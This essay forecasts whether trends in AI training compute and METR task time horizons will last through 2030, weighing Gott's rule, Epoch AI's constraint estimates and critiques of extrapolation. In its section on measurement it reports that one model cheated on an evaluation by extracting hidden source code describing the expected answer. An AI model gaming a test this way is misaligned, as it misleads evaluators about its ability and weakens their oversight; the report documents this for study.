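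Companies that keep their models closed seldom publish training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. Epoch AI uses the number and type of chips and the length of the run when it can find them. Otherwise it estimates compute from a model's test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when Epoch tried it on models whose compute it knew. It does not use test scores for reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation when they answer. Its mid-2025 list of the largest models therefore gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Growth could have slowed during 2026 without outsiders noticing, just as nobody in 1976 could tell that the airspeed record had stopped rising.

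### What the trend's age implies

Under Gott's rule, the chance that the trend lasts through 2030 depends on when it began. In 2022 Epoch AI found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. A trend that began in January 2010 was almost 17 years old in December 2026, which gives it an 81% chance of lasting another four years. One that began in January 2020 was almost seven years old, which gives it a 63% chance.

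Starting the trend around 2010 fits the half-rate criterion better than starting it in 2020. The growth rate, measured in doublings per year, more than tripled around 2010, while the change from fourfold to fivefold growth a year is small. The main reason to start in 2020 is that Epoch's series for language models begins that year.

Epoch AI compares the growth of training compute with some of the fastest technological expansions of recent decades at their peak. Mobile phone use doubled every year from 1980 to 1987, solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year from 2001 to 2010, and genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year from 2008 to 2015. Training compute has grown faster than any of them, and for about twice as long.

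### What "as long again" would require

Gott's rule also gives the trend an even chance of lasting until late 2043. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, its average pace since 2010, it would increase by about ten more orders of magnitude by then, and the largest run would use about 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

We can convert this into energy using Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained it with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 72 days, on chips that needed up to 27 megawatts. If the chips drew full power throughout, they used 1.7 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the run of 2043 would take 2 × 10²⁵ joules. The world uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year from all sources, so this run would use about 35,000 years' worth of the world's energy.

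The best AI chips have been getting 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to a 2025 study of power demand by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute. Even if that rate held for seventeen more years, making chips about 300 times as efficient, the run would still need more energy than the world uses in a century.

The trend would reach an impossible level well before 2043. If each year runs keep growing fivefold and chips keep improving by 40%, a single run will need all the energy the world uses in a year by about 2035. Under Gott's rule, the trend has a two in three chance of continuing past that date.

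By the same conversion, a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would need 0.14% of the world's yearly energy use at Llama's efficiency. That is about 6% of a year's American electricity, or less than 1% if chips are eight times as efficient by then. Energy therefore rules out the long futures that are likely under Gott's rule, but not four more years of growth. It is harder to say whether anyone can deliver that much power to the right places in time.

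### A projection from 2022

In 2022, Epoch AI tried to estimate when limits on spending would end the trend by repeating a calculation by the researcher Ryan Carey with newer data. Companies can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more compute for each dollar. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so growth in compute must eventually fall back to roughly the pace of Moore's law.

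| Scenario | Years for the cost of compute to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 | almost none | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle | 7 | 3 | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 | 6 | 18 years | 0.05 |

The weights were Epoch's own best guesses, and it called the results "projections, not predictions". Each scenario represented a range of dates. Judging roughly by their central dates, about a quarter of the weight was on the fast trend lasting beyond 2030. Gott's rule gave a 60% chance, based on the trend's age of 12 years at the time.

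In the simulations, the largest training run of 2025 uses about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Here are Epoch AI's later estimates for three large models released that year.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | Compared with the 2022 range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High | More than 3 times the upper end |
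| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | About at the upper end |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low | Inside |

Grok 4 was slightly larger than Grok 3, so the largest run of 2025 was well above the range. Two other leading models, however, were near or inside it.

This comparison is imperfect, partly because developers now do much more post-training, which is further training after the main run. A modern total may therefore include work that hardly existed in the data behind the projection. But even if post-training made up half of Grok 3's total, the rest would still exceed the upper end of the projection. The release date within the year also makes little difference, because Grok 3 came out in February. A more important difference is that Epoch took its growth rate from more than a hundred milestone models, and the record holder in any year tends to lie above a line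 fitted through all of them. The projection was too low for the largest run, but one company's unusually large runs are weak evidence that the whole trend sped up.

The range for 2030 ran from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹. Grok 4 reached the lower end in 2025.

### Power, chips, data and latency

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines four physical constraints that could stop training compute from growing fourfold a year. For each, it estimates how much would be available by 2030 and how large a training run that would allow.

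| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit of computing power, and tokens are the pieces of words, images or sound that a model trains on. Latency limits the size of a training run because each step has to wait for the one before it. Developers can process more data at each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data barely improves the model. Larger models also need more steps, so a large enough run would take too long.

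Epoch expected power to limit training runs first, followed by chips. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1's, but Epoch expected it to need only about 200 times the power. It assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

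To see whether one company could get that much power, Epoch started with 40 gigawatts of American data centre capacity and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need about 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. Epoch concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It did not try to settle whether companies would want to pay for them.

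The estimate allows the trend to continue through 2030 only if growth slows somewhat. If the record kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in spring 2029, by the time-to-ceiling formula, and 3 × 10³⁰ by the end of 2030, above the whole range for power. The table shows the average growth from Grok 4 that would lead to various sizes of run at the end of 2030.

| Largest run at end of 2030 (FLOP) | Average growth per year | Doublings per year, compared with the present pace |
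|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁸ | 2.2-fold | 50% |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 3-fold | 68% |
| 10³⁰ | 4-fold | 86% |
| 3 × 10³⁰ | 5-fold | 100% |

A record training run of 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be enough to keep average growth at half the present rate, and only the low end of the power estimates falls short of that. Epoch's analysis is therefore encouraging if the trend counts as lasting until 2030 when compute grows at half the present rate or faster, but not if compute has to keep growing fivefold a year.

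However, an average growth rate doesn't show whether a trend ended partway through the period. If compute grew fivefold a year until it hit a ceiling in 2029 and then stayed flat, its average growth would still be threefold a year, but the trend would have ended in 2029. Developers would probably see a power shortage coming and slow down earlier, though this isn't guaranteed.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic. It forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will be trained with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, or about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the starting point is Grok 4. It assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop, then checks the inputs one by one. Developers may use up public, human-written text before 2027, but the report predicts that they will switch to images, video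 and AI-generated data. The chips for one such training run would cost about $200 billion. Revenue at the leading AI companies had been tripling every year, and the report argues that if this continues it could justify the cost.

Chip supply may be a tighter constraint than the report suggests. In 2025 a single leading run used about 2.5% of the world's AI chips while it was under way, so according to the report, runs can keep growing faster than the total supply. But if runs grow fivefold a year while the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold, a run's share would double every year, reaching a quarter of all AI chips around the start of 2029 and all of them around the start of 2031. Longer runs would delay this, since training for twice as long takes half as many chips for the same amount of compute.

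Training runs also have limited room to get longer. Epoch AI estimates that leading runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, partly because better methods appear during the run. On this trend, leading runs would reach nine months around 2027. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and growth in chips did not speed up to compensate, compute would grow noticeably more slowly, but still about 3-fold to 3.6-fold a year.

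### The figures at the end of 2026

The physical evidence is strongest for the next two years, because a data centre that will open in 2028 is usually already under construction. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power of any known site, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, or 94 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Scaling up Llama's run by that factor, and training for 100 days instead of 72, gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size the record would have reached by December 2026 if it had stayed on trend. One site therefore has enough hardware for an on-trend run, although its owner, SpaceXAI, may not use all of it for one model.

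The same calculation for 2028 comes out lower. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028, enough for a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. An on-trend run would then be a little over twice as large. Less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles efficiency, could make up most of the shortfall, and the developer could also use several sites or train for longer. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for a single site had been doubling every seven months since August 2024. If Hyperion stays on schedule, the doubling time from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be nearly 11 months.

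The outlook for power is similar. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of electrical capacity for computing. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch's 2025 study with EPRI forecast that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. One site could reach the low end by growing 25% a year after 2028. To reach the high end, it would have to more than double every year, or the run would have to be spread over several sites, which Google DeepMind has already tried.

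Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may be only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026. Four more years of 2.5-fold growth would raise those quarterly shipments to almost 80 million H100-equivalents. In 2024, Epoch AI thought 100 million chips might be available for one training run, which looks plausible if growth continues but out of reach if it stops.

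Money looks like the tighter constraint. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At fourfold a year, Anthropic would be spending about $10 trillion a year by late 2030, roughly a third of current US GDP. That will not happen, so this spending trend has to end within four years.

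The companies that build most of the data centres are also nearing the limit of what they can pay for out of income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on savings, borrowing or new investors.

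The trend in training compute can continue, however, even if growth in spending slows sharply. The computing power that chips deliver per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch's trends page, while the cost of the largest runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year. If growth in cost fell to 1.5-fold a year, compute would still grow 2.2-fold a year, just at the half-rate threshold. Spending on the largest run would then rise fivefold over four years, compared with 150-fold at the present pace.

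AI companies can also take a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI points out that their computing power can therefore grow faster than the world's total for a few years, but that afterwards its growth will depend on how fast the world makes chips. Once a company's share has stopped rising and its training runs have stopped getting longer, its largest run will grow no faster than chip output. Chip output grows 2.5-fold a year, which is 57% of the present pace of the trend, measured in doublings per year. A small further slowdown in the growth of chip output would then end the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew at the same 2.5-fold rate, doubling every nine months.

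### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in training compute would probably slow soon because bigger projects take longer to plan and build. Investors do not know what a much larger model will earn, so they are likely to fund a scale-up in steps of perhaps tenfold and wait for the results of each step before funding the next. Compute therefore grows more slowly when each step takes longer.

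| What a company needs | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

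Epoch summarizes this table by saying that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and Epoch assumed that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch thought longer waits would delay it until about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch gets a later date because it lets the delays accumulate as compute grows. It also says the effect could be only half as strong as it estimated.

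The argument concerns all the compute a company owns, not just its largest training run. Epoch thought that developers could keep increasing the compute in training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for those runs. The essay therefore forecasts that growth in training runs will slow from about 2026 or 2027, and there has hardly been time to test this.

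Evidence on the waits is mixed. The data centres that Epoch AI tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, which fits the table, but xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. Companies' total compute has also grown faster than the essay assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the power capacity of the chips OpenAI used rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, about threefold a year. This suggests that investors have been paying for the next step before seeing what the last one earned. They can do that while they are confident, so the delays would matter most after a disappointment.

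### When people decide to stop

*AI in 2030* lists the most credible reasons why compute might leave its trend before 2030, including shortages of chips or power, a change of mood among investors, strict regulation, and the automation of AI research, which could speed growth up. Investors, governments and developers can all end a trend even when chips and power would allow much more growth. Developers might, for example, refuse to train a larger model until they know how to control it.

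A pause in training would not necessarily end the trend. If every leading developer stopped training for six months and then resumed fivefold annual growth, compute would grow 280-fold over four years, or about fourfold a year on average, instead of 625-fold. Average growth would fall to the half-rate threshold only if the pause lasted at least two of the four years.

The effect of a pause also depends on whether construction continues. A developer that stops training but keeps building data centres will have more chips when it starts again, and its next run could return to the old trend line. If investors stop paying, construction stops as well, and the two-year wait for a new site starts only when the money returns. A pause by one company may not affect the record if its rivals carry on, so an agreement between companies, or a law that applies to all of them, is a much greater threat to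 the trend.

Governments already use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it by mid-2025. Developers can still train models above the threshold. A law that banned training runs above some higher number would set a limit that doesn't depend on electric power or money, and forecasters could read that limit in the text once the law passed.

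The trend's age is not much help in estimating the risk of a deliberate halt either. Gott's rule gives a 17-year-old trend a hazard of about 6% a year from all causes combined. But for most of those 17 years, training runs were cheap and little known outside the field, so nobody had much reason to stop them, and the trend's survival is little evidence that the risk of a deliberate halt is small. That risk may well rise as the trend continues, because larger runs cost more, use more electricity and may produce more dangerous models, which gives people more reason to intervene.

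A forecaster therefore has to estimate this risk separately, based on what governments, investors and developers want and are able to do. If there is a 3% chance each year of a decision that permanently holds growth below half its present rate, the trend has an 89% chance of avoiding one for four years. If the yearly chance is 10%, this falls to 66%.

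## AI capability trends through 2030

Companies pay for larger training runs because they expect better models. Training compute is measured in FLOP, but there is no natural unit for how good a model is, so forecasters have to choose a measure before they can extend the trend in capabilities. Many choose the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

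### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks. For most of 2026, its suite had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, ranging from looking up a fact to training a small AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. About four software engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times without help, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI took.

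METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, two thirds of half-hour tasks and one third of two-hour tasks.

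METR measures task length in human time because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with single steps, according to its summary of the paper, also called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A one-hour horizon does not mean the model works for an hour or can do everything a person can do in an hour.

### Three doubling times from one series

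METR (2026) re-estimated models' time horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. It put OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023) at 3.5 minutes, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at one hour, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 3.6 hours and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours. The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 2.8 to 12 hours for Opus 4.5. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page it keeps up to date with new estimates.

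The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on where the fitted line starts. The table applies Gott's rule to each starting date as of December 2026. The last column extends each line from a horizon of 16 hours at the beginning of May 2026, counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

| Line fitted from | Doubling time | Age | Chance of lasting through 2030 | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
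| 2019 | 196 days | 7.8 years | 66% | about 3 working years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 3.9 years | 49% | nearly 70 working years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 2.9 years | 42% | about 5,000 working years |

The rule gives the fastest trend the lowest chance of lasting through 2030 only because that trend is the youngest. If a trend with an 89-day doubling time had begun in 2019, the rule would have given it the same 66%, even though that pace would lead by 2030 to tasks that take 5,000 years of human work, far longer than any METR could test.

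One trend can also end while another continues. If the doubling time went from 89 days back to 196, the 2024 trend would have ended by the half-rate criterion, but the 2019 trend would continue unchanged. The 2024 figure is also the least certain of the three. On METR's older set of tasks, with a slightly different set of models, it was 109 days instead of 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different range of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

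### Alexander's default of seven more years

Scott Alexander's May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten responds to a common argument against graphs like METR's, that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees but points out that this doesn't tell anyone when the growth will slow. He says forecasters who study the inputs to AI think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. For readers who don't trust those forecasters, he offers a default based on the Lindy effect. AI has been improving quickly since about 2019, so someone who treats the whole field as a mystery should expect roughly seven more years of rapid improvement, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

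He supports the default with the example of a walker who passes a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be astonishing. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely. Gott's rule gives chances of about one in 900 million and 86%. But the walker passes the geyser at a random time, whereas people started asking how long AI progress would last because it had already gone a long way. Questions prompted by a trend's size tend to come late in the trend's life, as they do with fads.

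The 22% depends on which version of the Lindy effect he means. He first writes that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it has already, and then, with the geyser, that the time on the sign should be the median prediction. In a Pareto distribution, the mean and median remaining time cannot both equal the age. With the median version, the tail exponent is 1 and the chance of two more years is 7/9, so the chance of an end within two years is 22%. With the mean version, the exponent is 2 and the chance of two more years is 7/9 squared, so the chance of an end is about 40%. The gap is wider for 2030. In May 2026 the trend needed about 4.6 more years to last through 2030, which has a 60% chance under the median version and 36% under the mean version.

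The trend may also have last changed shape more recently than 2019. METR's January table already showed a faster trend from 2024. If the pace did change then, the trend was about 2.4 years old when he wrote, and the median version gives a 45% chance of another change within two years, which could be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

He assumes that forecasters know nothing about the trend except its age, though he acknowledges that this is only half true. Forecasters know how long data centres take to build and what they cost. They don't know whether researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why larger training runs reliably produce better models. If compute drives most of the progress, the data centres now under construction make the trend less likely to end before 2028 than its age alone suggests, and limits on spending make it more likely to end between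 2028 and 2030.

A forecaster who knows nothing about a trend's causes can still look up what happened to other fast-growing things. Among the spells of rapid national growth that Pritchett and Summers collected, about a fifth of those that reached eight years went on to reach sixteen, whereas Gott's rule predicts half. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives an example closer to AI. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom boom ended, and Erdil counts at most two more doublings since then, after adjusting for inflation. In 2000, Gott's rule would have given the trend an even chance of lasting until 2010.

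### The burden of proof

Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI capabilities will never reach some frightening level. He says that those who have a model of the process should explain how it differs from existing ones, such as the AI Futures Project's timelines model, and that those who don't should explain why they aren't using the Lindy effect.

This is fair for the word "never", because a person who is sure that a growing quantity will stop short of some level needs to know something about a ceiling. But the default does not predict that the trend will reach the level either. Suppose the frightening level is a horizon of one working year, which is seven doublings above 16 hours and would take about 3.8 years at the 2019 pace. Alexander's rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 65% chance of lasting that long on the median version and 42% on the mean version. A sceptic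 who said in May 2026 that AI would probably not get there by early 2030 would therefore have agreed with the mean version and disagreed with the median version.

A sceptic commenting on a later post at Astral Codex Ten asked believers to compare their forecasts with the many failed predictions of technology and doom, and to give a structural reason why the same blind spots could not affect theirs. Another commenter replied that AI has improved in visible steps, from simple chatbots to models that search the web, reason and carry out whole tasks, so sceptics should explain why the sequence would stop now. Alexander's earlier post does not answer the first commenter's request, because every forecasting mistake it lists is a slowdown that failed to arrive when someone predicted it. The list leaves out booms that forecasters wrongly expected to continue, such as the one in internet revenue.

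### A plateau fitted to METR's data

Alexander ranks *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* first on his list. In this preprint, dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, where the time horizon's growth in hours stops speeding up and starts slowing down, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint.

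A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. In the data used for the fit, the leading models released just before and after the inflection date, o3 and Grok 4, had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The fitted curve must therefore level off between three and four hours.

The result depends heavily on the scale used to fit the curves. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. On that scale, missing GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the total squared error, while predicting double GPT-4's five minutes adds less than 30. The shape of the curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models, and the first five years of data have little effect. The average squared error was 27 for the sigmoid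 and 340 for METR's exponential, but METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair.

They also propose a second model that explains the trend by treating an AI model's capability as the product of two things, the quality of the basic language model and the gain from training it to reason step by step, which OpenAI's o1-preview introduced in September 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids first grows exponentially, then slows by a step each time a component flattens, and levels off after the last one does. In their fit, basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

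This resembles the airspeed record, in which each type of engine had its own plateau. A model with only two components has to level off unless someone adds a third, so its assumptions already contain the conclusion, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They leave it to experts to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

Eleven days before the date on the preprint, METR had published a time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 5.3 hours on the new tasks and 4.8 on the old ones, which is above the ceiling of the preprint's simple sigmoid. That estimate had a wide interval, so it could have exceeded the ceiling by chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which was 16 hours or more, at least four times the ceiling. The slower exponential was also too low. Doubling every 196 days from 173 minutes in November 2025 gives about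 five hours in the spring of 2026, less than a third of METR's figure.

Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They judged every curve by the same data they had used to fit it, because 15 models were too few to hold any back. Their date was wrong, but that does not refute their more general claim that the data cannot exclude a plateau. If the horizon follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 hours, its growth rate at 16 hours has fallen by only 16%, which would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to 106 days. METR's estimates are too uncertain for anyone to detect that slowdown, yet by the half-rate criterion the trend would end at 50 hours, less than two doublings later.

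### Why later measurements cannot settle the matter

METR considers its measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so measuring it requires tasks that the model often fails. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. A model that completes nearly every task would get similar results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 60.

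Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon METR calculates for such a model depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts. In September, METR (2026) instead based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

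In a re-analysis published in October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal steps on METR's scale represent equal gains in ability. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student together. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 scores they used. They found that for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken is almost unrelated to how hard the task is for an AI. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look equal on METR's plot.

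This does not remove the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their ability scores without converting them into human time, the rescaled scores nearly matched METR's horizons. Their correction mostly affects models from GPT-4's era, and the different methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should keep getting harder at the same steady rate as present ones, which go up to about 30 hours. If a 300-hour task turned out to be mostly more of the same work, the time horizon could grow tenfold with little improvement in the models. If it required a new kind of planning, the horizon could stall while the models kept improving. Either way the trend would change, and a forecaster would have trouble telling whether the models or the tasks had caused it. In *General capability*, Lewis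 (2026) extends the objection to AI capability as a whole. Saying that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall requires a scale on which each step is an equal amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is an equal amount of warming, and he argues that no such scale exists for AI capability.

METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that takes judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff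 found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by trial and error because a program can check the answers. Training a model this way to choose research directions is much harder because success is vague and slow to appear. Exponential growth may therefore last through 2030 for checkable work while other abilities improve more slowly. Whether "the" capability trend has ended would then depend on which kind of work the forecaster meant.

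### Signs of acceleration and signs of delay

Other evidence from late 2026 conflicts even on the direction of change. According to TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

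In a November 2026 post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration in AI capabilities to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, the faster pace will probably last only as long as spending keeps growing.

An acceleration also changes a trend's shape. If the pace doubled in October 2025, a forecaster who measures the trend's age from the last change has a trend barely a year old, and Gott's rule gives it about a one in five chance of lasting through 2030. The half-rate criterion counts only slowdowns, so the doubling would not end the trend under that criterion. A trend that ended by speeding up would not reassure anyone worried about AI becoming powerful too soon.

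Naam argues that the popular charts exaggerate, citing figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's series to current models gives 80% horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length, since METR estimates that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the skilled generalists it recruits.

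A constant gap would not affect how long the trend lasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 months at the fastest pace in METR's table. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months of data from one company cannot show that the trend has slowed, but they measure real work, which METR's suite does only indirectly.

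### Extrapolating without a mechanism

Forecasters often treat METR's line as evidence about much more than software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which called the benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The article also says people share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Critics object that a trend line is evidence about the future only if someone can explain what causes it and why that cause will persist. The physicist David Deutsch has made this argument about statistical trends in general. He holds that a prediction that a trend will continue explains nothing without a causal account that would be hard to alter to fit some other result.

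Erdil's version of the objection is more practical. He argues that without an account of causes, a forecaster doesn't know which trend to extend. He wanted to know when AI could do all the work that people now do remotely, which no benchmark measures. Extending the trend in the share of American income that goes to workers gives an answer of a century or more. Extending the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia at its average growth rate, up to the $20 trillion a year that he estimates remote work earns worldwide, gives seven or eight years from April 2025. Erdil thought revenue was the better guide but expected its growth to slow, as growth that fast usually does. His preferred curve has the growth rate fall by about 30% with each doubling, so the trend would fail the half-rate criterion after two doublings.

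Refusing to extrapolate is also a forecast. Someone who plans for 2030 as if AI will stay roughly as it is assumes that the time horizon, which has doubled at least every seven months since 2019, will not double even once from 16 hours in more than four years. Under Gott's rule, a trend that old has only about a 6% chance of ending before the next doubling. A planner can still believe it will end that soon, but needs a reason, such as a known ceiling.

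The cost forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's study extrapolated past trends without accounting for their causes, yet their errors averaged out to about zero for up to eleven years ahead. So a trend can be evidence even when its cause is unknown, at least among technologies that kept improving. But most of the study's technologies improved far more slowly than AI, and their progress was measured in dollars, which mean the same thing at every point on the graph.

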